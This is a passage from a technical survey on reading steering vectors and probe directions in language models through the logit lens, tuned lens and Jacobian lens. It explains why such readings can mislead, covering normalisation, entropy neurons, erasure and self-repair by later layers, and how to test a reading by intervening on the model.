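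Belrose and colleagues tested for causal relevance by finding the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens's output and removing them from the model's own states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. This is evidence only about the few directions that most influence the lens's output, so it does not show whether the lens gives the right sign for an arbitrary direction.

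A tuned lens trained on one model can be reused on a fine-tuned version of it, so someone can read a direction from a chat model without training a new one. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. The lens did about as well on chat data as one trained on Vicuna itself, and only slightly worse on ordinary text.

### The Jacobian lens

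The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained matrix with an average of measured Jacobians. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues defined it as

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average $\bar J_\ell$ is taken over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, every position $t$ where a change could enter, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards where it could have an effect. The method needs no training, and as few as 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding known concepts. Setting $\bar J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

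One reads a direction $v$ by taking its dot product with $\bar J_\ell^\top w_t$ for every token $t$. *J-Comm* (2026), a method for passing internal states between models, multiplies the token vectors by the final gain before applying $\bar J_\ell^\top$. It then scales each resulting vector to length one, so the dot products rank tokens by their cosine similarity with $v$.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to rank tokens by their dot product with a direction $v$, and reports both the highest and the lowest. It also approximates $v$ as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, which gives a list with fewer near-duplicate tokens. Non-negative weights cannot represent tokens that the direction suppresses, but those can be found by also decomposing $-v$ or by using the ranking.

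The J-lens improves on the logit lens mainly in the model's middle layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested both on prompts where the model must infer an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards and ranked "Mars" lower, probably because its training rewards predicting the final answer.

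Of the three lenses, the J-lens ranked the known concepts highest in all six sets of such prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two sets and large for four, including prompts that involved several languages or the order of arithmetic operations. On multi-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction from the state changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. None of the lenses gave readable results in the first third of the model, and all three agreed in the last few layers.

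These tests measured how well the lenses recover concepts the model is using, not how well they predict the next token. The J-lens was worse than the plain logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the model, probably in part because it covers effects on the current position and all later ones. A high J-lens score therefore means that the direction makes a token more likely at some point, perhaps many words later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried a version restricted to $t' = t$, which comes closer to measuring a direction's effect on the next token.

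The Jacobian calculation on Sonnet 4.5 stopped one layer before the end by default, because including the last layer sometimes made the token lists noisier. This seems reasonable for finding concepts, but it is risky for telling promotion from suppression, because it leaves out the last layer's effect, and the final layers of GPT-2 have the most suppression neurons.

In an outside check on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers, *MicroLens* compares the logit lens's and J-lens's directions for each of 203 words. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. At layer 8, the two methods would therefore rank the vocabulary in almost unrelated ways for most directions.

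Neither direction was better for every purpose. Replacing one country with another at the country's own token worked far more often with J-lens directions (73% against 2% at layer 20), but pushing the last token towards a chosen answer worked from layer 6 to 8 with the logit lens's direction and only from layer 22 to 30 with the J-lens's. These pushes were as long as the state, so the result shows that a large vector along a token's own unembedding can reach the output from early layers with its sign intact. The reversal in the two-coordinate example is therefore a possibility to check for, not the normal case. The plain reading may even be the better guide for a vector added at the last position to change the next token, while the J-lens seems more useful when the vector acts on earlier text that the model will use later.

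### What averaging hides

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. They show that in four open models, the largest singular values of the average differ from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts.

This objection is weaker than it sounds when the goal is to read a direction. Because averaging is linear, $w_t \cdot \bar J_\ell v$ equals the average of $w_t \cdot Jv$ over the prompts and positions, apart from differences in the normalisation scale. The J-lens score is therefore a correct average of first-order effects, but it doesn't measure their spread. If a direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its score for that token is zero, the same as for a direction that has no effect on the logit.

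The average can also have a different sign from the usual effect. If nine contexts in ten have an effect of +0.5 and the tenth has an effect of −6.5, the average is −0.2. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did find large outliers, with some Jacobians far larger than the rest. They tried medians and outlier filters, which made little difference to how well the lens recovered concepts. Nobody seems to have checked whether these methods change the signs of individual scores.

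Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of the averaged response to a direction of length one into three factors:

$$\lVert \bar J v \rVert = a(v)\; \rho_\tau(v)\; \rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a(v)$, is the average size of the response in individual cases. The other two lie between 0 and 1: $\rho_\tau(v)$ is high if the response points the same way at every later position, and $\rho_c(v)$ is high if it points the same way in different contexts. A document's topic would have a high $\rho_\tau$ because it affects many later words alike, whereas a word's part of speech would have a low one. A rule such as "today is opposite day" lowers $\rho_c$ because it changes what the same information should lead to. A direction with a weak J-lens reading may therefore have large effects that differ between positions or contexts.

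To find out which of these has happened, one can compute $w_t \cdot Jv$ separately on a few dozen prompts and report the share with a positive sign. A score of 0.2 supports the claim that the direction promotes the token if the sign is positive on 95% of prompts, but not if it is positive on only 55%.

Averaging over ordinary text is meant to separate what a direction generally does from what it does in one prompt. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, describes its averaged directions as reflecting a general disposition to produce a word. Someone who wants to know what a steering vector will do in customer-service conversations needs to average over those conversations instead, using the same method.

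The J-lens may work worst at early layers for words with several meanings. *MicroLens* reports that the J-lens ranked a country first or second among all words at the country's own token from layer 1 onwards. For common words in antonym and translation tasks, it ranked the word only about 200th at layer 4. The more senses a dictionary listed for a word, the worse its rank tended to be, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 in the two tasks. "Flat", for example, has 24 listed senses and "decorative" has one. *MicroLens* attributes this to averaging, because later layers process a name consistently but don't do so for "flat" until the context has settled its meaning. The explanation fits, but words with many senses also tend to be short and frequent, so other properties of common words could be responsible. Either way, if such a word is missing from a direction's J-lens list, that is weak evidence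 that the direction is unrelated to the word.

The average Jacobian and the tuned lens's matrix are more closely related than their definitions suggest. By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian would equal the least-squares matrix for predicting the final state if the states were normally distributed and fully determined the output. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from normal, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. When the two corrected readings of a direction agree, the result at least does not depend on whether the correction uses correlations or derivatives.

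### Cosines with input and output token vectors

Some researchers have compared directions from earlier layers with the token vectors without any correction. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. For behaviours such as expressing uncertainty or backtracking, they subtracted the average state over all their data from the average state in passages that showed the behaviour, at every layer. They then computed the cosine of each resulting vector with every token's input embedding and unembedding vector, and kept only the largest cosine of each kind for each layer.

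In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama-8B, the vectors from the first layers were very similar to some input embedding. In the corresponding Qwen-14B model, the similarities were more even across layers. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that early vectors in the Llama model mostly represent particular tokens and not behaviours. They avoided those layers and chose to steer at layer 12 in the Llama model and at layers 24 to 29 in the Qwen model.

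The maximum cosine works as a warning sign for this purpose, but it is of little use for judging promotion and suppression. If a vector's cosines with the unembedding range from −0.30 to +0.07, the maximum is 0.07, about what chance produces in a Llama model of this size. The vector would look unrelated to any token even though it points strongly away from one. Multiplying it by −1 would raise the maximum to 0.30. Venhoff and colleagues both added and subtracted their vectors, so the smallest cosine matters as well as the largest. Reporting both, with their tokens, would take no extra computation.

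The negative end can matter for detecting token-specific vectors too, because tokens that are more common in the baseline enter a difference of means with a negative sign. Before the first layer, in models that add no separate position vector, the state is simply the input embedding $e_t$ of the current token. The difference of means there is

$$v = \sum_t \left(p^+_t - p^-_t\right) e_t$$

where $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the shares of positions with token $t$ in the two sets of text. If "Wait" makes up 10% of the positions in backtracking passages and 1% in the baseline, the vector contains 0.09 times the embedding of "Wait". Later layers add information about context, but this component can persist for some time.

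These two models store input and output vectors in separate matrices, so a high cosine with an input embedding has a clear meaning. GPT-2 and Gemma use one matrix for both, so a direction's maximum cosine with the input embeddings is the same as its maximum cosine with the output vectors. In such models, a strong alignment with "Wait" could mean that "Wait" is the current token or that it is likely to come next, and we can't tell which from the vector alone.

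The same confusion arises with the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Both models tie their embedding and unembedding matrices. If the input embedding stayed in place, such a model would tend to repeat each token, so later layers have to cancel or outweigh it. In Oskin's model, which also ties the matrices, the first two layers erase the input token's embedding and store the token along other directions. An early vector that contains a token's embedding can therefore align strongly with that token's unembedding but have little or no positive effect on its logit.

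One way to separate the two meanings is to use the same tokens in both sets of prompts at the positions where one takes the states, so that the embeddings cancel in the difference. If that isn't possible, one can compute $w_t \cdot Jv$ on real prompts. A component that only records the current token should contribute little after the later layers have acted, while one that helps predict the next token should still have a positive effect.

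### Probe weights with no readable tokens

A plain reading can also produce nothing. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five reasoning models to predict which steps of a written solution are important. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, using activations from before the model had written any of the later steps. The researchers tried to interpret the probes' weights with the logit lens and other standard tools, but found nothing.

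This shows that the probe's weights have no obvious meaning in terms of output tokens. It does not show that the models lack a representation of importance, since the probes could detect it, and probes trained on one model's states could predict another model's labels. It also leaves open whether this representation affects the output.

The probe's design makes a readable result unlikely in any case. The probe was a small neural network with 128 hidden units, and its input was the concatenated states from all layers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers of 3,584 coordinates, each hidden unit has about 100,000 weights. Splitting these weights by layer gives thousands of vectors across the hidden units, none of which is the direction for importance. The sign of each vector's effect also depends on the weight its hidden unit gets in the probe's second step. Probes on single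 layers performed about equally well, but none matched the full probe, so the information is spread across layers.

Even a linear probe on one layer could have failed in the same way. Its weights would include noise-cancelling terms, which the covariance correction for probes removes, and would be in an earlier layer's coordinates. Oskin shows that a mismatch in coordinates can hide a real connection. The correlation was −0.02 between what one component writes, scored through the unembedding, and what a later component detects, scored in its own layer's coordinates. It rose to 0.28 when Oskin scored both in the later layer's coordinates.

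It is also possible that importance has no single-token name, or that the model represents it in a form it doesn't use for choosing words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues split the directions for ordinary concepts into a part made from a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the direction's squared length but accounted for nearly all of the direction's influence on which concept the model named. If so little of a nameable concept's direction is readable, the direction for an abstract property such as importance could easily have no readable part.

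A positive control would make a null result more informative. One could train the same kind of probe on the same layer for something the model certainly puts into words, such as the language of the text, and read its weights the same way. If "French" and "Spanish" appeared for the control and nothing appeared for importance, the difference would be evidence about importance. If the control were also unreadable, the problem would be the method.

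## Effects that the alignment misses

Adding a direction that is nearly perpendicular to every token's unembedding vector can still change a prediction considerably, and adding one that is closely aligned with a token's unembedding vector can leave that token's logit unchanged. The final normalisation alone can cause both effects, even when the vector is added after the last layer.

### How normalisation changes a direction's effect

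RMSNorm divides the final state $h$ by $\rho = \lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$, which changes when one adds $\alpha v$. Write $\hat h$ for the state scaled to length one. The state's length then grows at the rate $\hat h \cdot v$, and the normalised state changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\frac{h+\alpha v}{\rho(\alpha)}\right|_{\alpha=0} = \frac{v}{\rho} - \frac{(\hat h\cdot v)\,\hat h}{\rho} = \frac{v_\perp}{\rho}$$

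Let $v_\perp$ be the part of $v$ perpendicular to the current state $h$. The logit of token $t$ changes at the rate $w_t \cdot v_\perp/\rho$, not $w_t \cdot v/\rho$. LayerNorm gives the same result if we first subtract the mean from both $h$ and $v$.

The part of $v$ that lies along the state $h$ has no effect. In the extreme case where $v$ equals $h$, the token list looks convincing because it starts with the model's own top predictions. But adding $v$ only doubles the norm of the state, and the normalisation cancels this. A difference of means can contain such a component if one set of prompts produces states with larger norms than the other.

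Now suppose instead that $v$ is perpendicular to the state and to every token vector. Its alignment with each token is zero, and so is the effect of a very small step. A large step lengthens the state, though, and this shrinks every logit by the same factor. Without biases,

$$\text{logit}'_t = \frac{\text{logit}_t}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A vector a tenth as long as the state shrinks the logits by only 0.5%, but one 1.73 times as long halves them. Halving logits of 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities from 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. Adding $-v$ has the same effect because it lengthens the state just as much. But if the state already has a component along $v$, subtracting some of $v$ shortens the state and makes the model more confident.

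### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about a dozen directions in the smallest GPT-2 barely align with any of its 50,257 token vectors. The model has 768 dimensions, and the singular values of its unembedding drop almost to zero at around the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues call the directions beyond that point an effective null space.

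They found it by following up on a group of neurons in the model's last layer that had long output vectors but whose scores hardly varied across the vocabulary. Training penalises large weights, so vectors this long had to be useful for something. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had already named them entropy neurons and suggested that they control how spread out a prediction is, which is usually measured by entropy.

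Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average over 25,600 tokens of web text. To separate the direct path from the path through the normalisation, they measured the change in the model's loss twice, first letting the normalisation scale respond and then holding it at its original value. The two measurements differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, only a small fraction of the effect remained once the scale was fixed. The entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely in the effective null space.

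Entropy neurons were also found in other models of up to 7 billion parameters. About 80% of their effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% did in Pythia and Gemma, so a reading of direct effects would have missed less in those two. Xu's 2026 results suggest that such weak directions still matter in newer models, including Qwen3-8B.

An entropy neuron can have a large effect on a model's confidence. When GPT-2 read a 100-token passage twice in a row, it became much more certain during the second copy. Holding one entropy neuron at its average level from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to a further 70%. The neuron normally limits how certain the model becomes, and a list of its highest-scoring tokens would not show this.

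One can check whether a direction might act this way by computing how much of its length lies in the weakest singular directions. Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 12 for GPT-2 and the bottom 40 of 4,096 for LLaMA2 7B. A random direction would have about 12.5% of its length there in GPT-2 and about 10% in LLaMA2. If a direction's share is much higher, it may have a large effect despite a low alignment.

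Even a clear token list can mislead about a neuron's effect on the whole distribution. One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet a higher activation moves the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies of ordinary text. According to Stolfo and colleagues, this happens because the model on average overpredicts common tokens, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

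### Weak directions that serve attention

Directions that have little direct effect on the logits can also be essential to attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier positions, even when none of them is relevant. In many models, the excess goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) traced the attention sink in LLaMA2 models to the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward block writes a very long vector at the first token's position, almost entirely within these directions. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers replace it with a prediction.

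Removing only the weakest 5% of directions from that block's output severely damaged the model's predictions. To find out whether the damage came from the sink, Cancedda swapped components between texts instead of deleting them. Every text begins with the same special token, so the swap left the first position intact and disturbed all the others. The weakest directions then lost their special importance, but regained it when Cancedda filtered the first position alone.

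With those directions preserved, removing another 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Reading the long vector at the first position through the unembedding would reveal almost nothing, although attention heads throughout the model depend on it.

### Later layers that erase what earlier ones wrote

A direction with a strong alignment can fail because later layers remove it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented this in a four-layer model. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio

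$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. When the researchers subtracted this output from the information that the six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the output itself.

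The erasure also cancelled much of the head's apparent effect on the logits. Across 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues measured the head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the top two tokens and the later heads' response to that contribution. On average, the later heads removed 0.61 units for each unit the first head appeared to add.

They then wrote prompts designed to make the alignment misleading. The head's output aligned with " bottom", so they used a prompt about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the". The model correctly predicted " bottom", and the head appeared to help. But its apparent contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it could not have been using the prompt. A head that always favours " bottom" by a fixed amount would also produce this result. The erasure results suggest that most of such a bias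 would not reach the output, but even together the two experiments do not measure the head's total effect on this prompt.

That study covered one head in a very small model, whereas *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers wrote in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model and developed during pretraining. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so conclusions about persistence drawn from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

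A cosine of −0.2 is a modest effect, since the second of two equally long successive contributions removes a fifth of the first. But this is an average, and individual directions differ widely. Patrawala and colleagues computed how a layer responds to small changes in its input. They then looked at the 50 directions that individually accounted for the most variance in the previous layer's contribution, and together for a little over 15% of it. Where the opposition was present, many of these directions had a response near −1, so the next layer removed as much as the previous one had added. Another group had a response near +0.5, so the next layer amplified them by half. Where the opposition was absent, most responses were near zero.

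For a unit vector $v$, the layer's response along $v$ to a small change along $v$ is $v \cdot Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer's contribution alone. A value of −1 means that the layer removes the component along $v$. But the layer may also write to other directions in response to that component, which $v \cdot Jv$ does not measure, so the information can remain in the model after the component is gone.

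Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need very large coefficients partly because later layers oppose the added vector. When they scaled up a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew almost in proportion, but that layer began to lose its capacity to correct once the contribution was more than twice its normal size. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, though they did not test this.

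Contributions to a logit also often cancel in the final sum. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. At that ratio, a net contribution of +10 is the sum of +80 from components that support the token and −70 from components that oppose it. A strongly aligned component then supplies a small part of one of two large sums that nearly cancel.

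### Compensation when a component is removed

Removing a direction can also have less effect than its alignment suggests, because later layers can compensate. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output on 1,209 factual prompts and added up the resulting changes in later layers' contributions to the logit. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

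The compensation came from some later attention layers, which contributed more than before, and from some late feed-forward blocks, which lowered the top token's logit less than they normally do. The earliest layers showed the reverse mismatch, with almost no direct effect but a large total effect when removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether later parts of a model compensate when an individual attention head is ablated on ordinary training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, removing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3.

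Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed partial repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. It ranged from hardly any to more than the original effect, in which case removing a head that seemed to support the correct token raised that token's logit. Because of this variation, no single correction factor can convert a head's direct effect into its total effect.

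Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the state by its scale. Removing a head usually shortens the state, because the head's output tends to point partly along it, and dividing by the smaller scale then enlarges all the remaining logits. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, there are no biases, and the scale falls by about 2%. Removing the head's direct effect leaves 14.5, and the smaller scale raises this to about 14.79. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the scale fell on about 91% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects.

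Patrawala and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as that contribution instead of opposing it. This effect was strongest in the early layers. They caution that removing the contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so this response may have a different cause from the ordinary opposition between layers.

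These experiments removed parts of the model's own computation. They give reason to expect that removing a direction may lower a token's logit much less than adding the direction raises it, but they do not show that a model would compensate for a trained vector added from outside.

### A correct count that loses in the last layers

Late layers can also override information that would have given the right answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama, Qwen and Gemma models count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

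Linear probes recovered the count from the state at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer. Some of the information was therefore already missing there, so late suppression cannot explain the whole failure.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to prompts that the models got wrong, and tracked the gap in probability between the model's eventual answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, attention added about 9 points and the feed-forward block about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block caused nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points. Models with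 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

The gap also widens if a layer raises the wrong answer without lowering the correct one, so "suppression" may be too specific. The prompts also all led to a wrong answer, so the gap had to favour that answer by the end. In a separate experiment that gives more direct evidence, the researchers copied the output of one last-layer head in Qwen from a prompt where the model favoured the correct count into a prompt with a different count. This moved the model further from the correct answer, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts.

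A direction for "two letters" in the middle of such a model might have "2" at the top of its token list, yet steering with it could still produce "1". Datta and colleagues did not test this. Their probes show that the count can be recovered, but not that its direction aligns with the right digit.

The residual stream can also contain information that doesn't affect the answer because it is irrelevant to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, probes recovered the colours and materials of background objects from the residual stream almost perfectly while the model answered a yes-or-no question about another object. The logits for "Yes" and "No" contained little of this information. A direction could therefore represent a background colour in the model without affecting the answer to such a question.

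### Attention, later positions and phrases

A direction can work by changing where the model attends. Leaving aside how a head encodes position, and holding the normalisation scale fixed, adding $v$ to the state at position $j$ changes the score with which position $i$ attends to $j$ by

$$\frac{q_i\cdot W_K v}{\rho_j\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the head's keys with the layer's gain folded in, $\rho_j$ is the normalisation scale at $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The unembedding does not appear in this formula, so a direction with no alignment to any token can still have a large effect. Raising the score by 2 multiplies the attention on position $j$, relative to any other position, by 7.4. The effect on the output depends on what the head copies from position $j$.

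Directions can also carry signals between other components. Oskin built a small circuit by adding new components to a trained model, and found that a randomly drawn direction could carry a signal from one of them to another in a later layer. That direction's token list would be noise, but the receiving component could turn the signal into a specific word.

The alignment also describes only the prediction at the position where the vector is added. McGrath and colleagues point out that a change at one position can reach another only through attention, so its direct effect on every later prediction is zero. If someone adds a vector only to the user's question, all its effects on the later words of the model's reply are indirect. The Jacobian lens includes such effects on average, but expresses them as scores for single tokens.

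Many behaviours take more than one token to express. The replies "I can help" and "I cannot help" both begin with "I", so a direction's score for "I" does not separate them. The difference appears at the next token, after the model has processed "I". For a phrase of $n$ tokens, the log probability is a sum over steps:

$$\log p(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

A vector added at every step can change the log probability of every token in a phrase, and these changes add up. If it raises the log probability of each token in a 20-token phrase by 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a token list, the phrase becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. A vector that strongly promotes only the first token may fail to produce the rest, so promoting the first token of a tool call doesn't show that a vector will steer the model to complete the call.

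## Testing a reading by intervening on the model

An alignment reading predicts which tokens will become more likely when someone adds a direction to the residual stream. Running the model with the direction added tests that prediction and also catches failures that are hard to see in the weights, such as a later layer that cancels the direction.

### Setting up the test

It is best to write the prediction down before running anything. One picks a few tokens that should rise and a few that should fall, along with prompts on which both kinds have some chance of appearing. These prompts should be different from the ones that produced the direction. The quantity to measure is the gap between the average logits of the two groups:

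$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P}\text{logit}_t(\alpha) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\text{logit}_t(\alpha)$$

Here $P$ holds the tokens that should rise, $S$ holds those that should fall, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. Using logits avoids the dependence on starting probabilities that makes changes in probability hard to compare. If $\bar w_P$ and $\bar w_S$ are the average folded token vectors of the two groups, the alignment predicts

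$$D(\alpha) - D(0) \approx \frac{\alpha\, v \cdot (\bar w_P - \bar w_S)}{\rho}$$

If the measured change divided by the predicted change is close to 1, the direct reading was right. A ratio of 0.2 means that later layers remove most of the predicted effect, a ratio of 3 means that they amplify it, and a negative ratio means that they reverse it.

One then repeats the run at several strengths, from perhaps a twentieth of the state's length up to the strength intended for use, because a single strength can mislead. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports steering models from one software tool to another, for example from a weather lookup to a web search. In eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, a coefficient of 0.3 switched none of the 20 pairs of tools, 0.5 switched up to half, and 0.7 switched at least 85%. As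 the coefficient grew, the state moved smoothly towards the target tool, but the tool name in the output flipped at a single point. Someone who tried only 0.3 and looked only at the text would have concluded that the direction did nothing.

The next run adds $-v$. Whatever the alignment contributes should reverse, so the two runs together separate it from effects that don't depend on the sign:

$$\text{reversing part} = \frac{\Delta D(\alpha) - \Delta D(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{constant part} = \frac{\Delta D(\alpha) + \Delta D(-\alpha)}{2}$$

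where $\Delta D(\alpha) = D(\alpha) - D(0)$. If adding $v$ raises the gap by 1.4 and adding $-v$ lowers it by 0.6, the reversing part is 1.0 and the constant part is 0.4. The constant part could come from the normalisation, which a large vector at right angles to the state affects equally with either sign. Without the second run, one would credit the alignment with the full 1.4.

Random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions, show how large an effect to expect from any disturbance of that size. By chance alone, the direction would have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors 1 time in 20, and a larger effect than all of 99 random vectors 1 time in 100. As with cosines, control directions built the same way as the real one are a stricter test.

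One can test whether the model relies on the direction by setting the state's component along $v$ to its average on prompts without the behaviour. If it does, the gap should shrink on prompts where the component was above that average. A small change in the gap is weak evidence against the reading, because later layers often compensate for the intervention.

For a vector from an earlier layer, it is useful to do another run with the vector added after the last block instead of at its own layer, which leaves only the direct effect. Apart from changes in the normalisation scale, any difference between the two runs is due to the layers in between.

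These measurements vary from prompt to prompt, so it is worth reporting the share of prompts on which the gap moved in the predicted direction. The result also applies only to the vector tested. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, so their token lists could differ despite their shared purpose.

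### Vectors trained on mathematics problems

The plain reading should work best for a vector added after the last block, where only the normalisation comes between it and the unembedding. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each layer, including the last, of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and training adjusted a single vector to make correct answers more frequent, with the model's weights frozen.

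In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Training the whole model raised it to 43.8%, so the vector achieved about half the gain of full training. In these runs the model sampled each token according to its probability, so a vector could have helped just by sharpening the probabilities. But accuracy also rose from 24.8% to 38.7% when the model always chose its most likely token, which sharper probabilities alone can't explain.

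The token with the highest cosine to this vector was "To", at 0.37, compared with about 0.07 expected for the top token of a random direction in a model of this size. Several other top tokens were variants of the same word, such as ".To" and "-to". On 1,000 problems, the vector also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mostly at the first token of the answer. This makes sense because "To" is a natural way to begin a solution ("To find the area...") and is rarely a likely next word later on.

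Sinii and colleagues then produced the predicted effect by hand, appending "To" to each prompt and running the model without the vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with either way of choosing tokens, about 75% of the vector's gain. This strongly supports the reading, because the alignment picked out one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 and that token alone reproduced most of the improvement.

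The Llama result is weaker. The highest cosines were 0.12 for "final" and 0.11 for "Step", both well above the roughly 0.07 expected by chance. The rest of the top ten fits the theme, with "Steps", "format", "solution" and more variants of "final". But the chance estimate assumes random directions and ignores components that trained vectors tend to share, so the margin is weaker evidence than it looks.

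"Step" rose most in probability, although "final" had both the higher cosine and the higher dot product (1.69 against 1.32). The likely reason is again the starting probability, since many solutions begin with "Step 1" and few begin with "final". The order of the scores could also be wrong, because the researchers multiplied the vector by the raw unembedding and left out the final normalisation, including its gain. The gain can matter a good deal. Wu and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.81 between raw and gain-adjusted token vectors in Gemma 3 4B. Leaving out the gain is unlikely to explain a cosine of 0.37 with "To", but it could easily reverse the order of cosines as close as 0.12 and 0.11. It doesn't affect the measured changes in probability, which come from running the full model.

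The Llama vector also did less for accuracy. It raised the average from 11.7% to 14.7% when the model sampled tokens, but only from 21.5% to 21.6% when the model always chose the most likely one. Much of its small benefit may therefore come from making the model sample its most likely tokens more often. Appending "Step" to the prompt improved accuracy in both settings, and beat the vector when the model always chose the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector is harmful at later positions because it promotes the same tokens at every step.

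The plain reading is already incomplete for a vector added one layer earlier. Qwen's second-to-last-layer vector reached 36.9%, but adding it after the last block gave only about the same improvement as the last-layer vector. The rest of its gain therefore depended on how the last block processed it.

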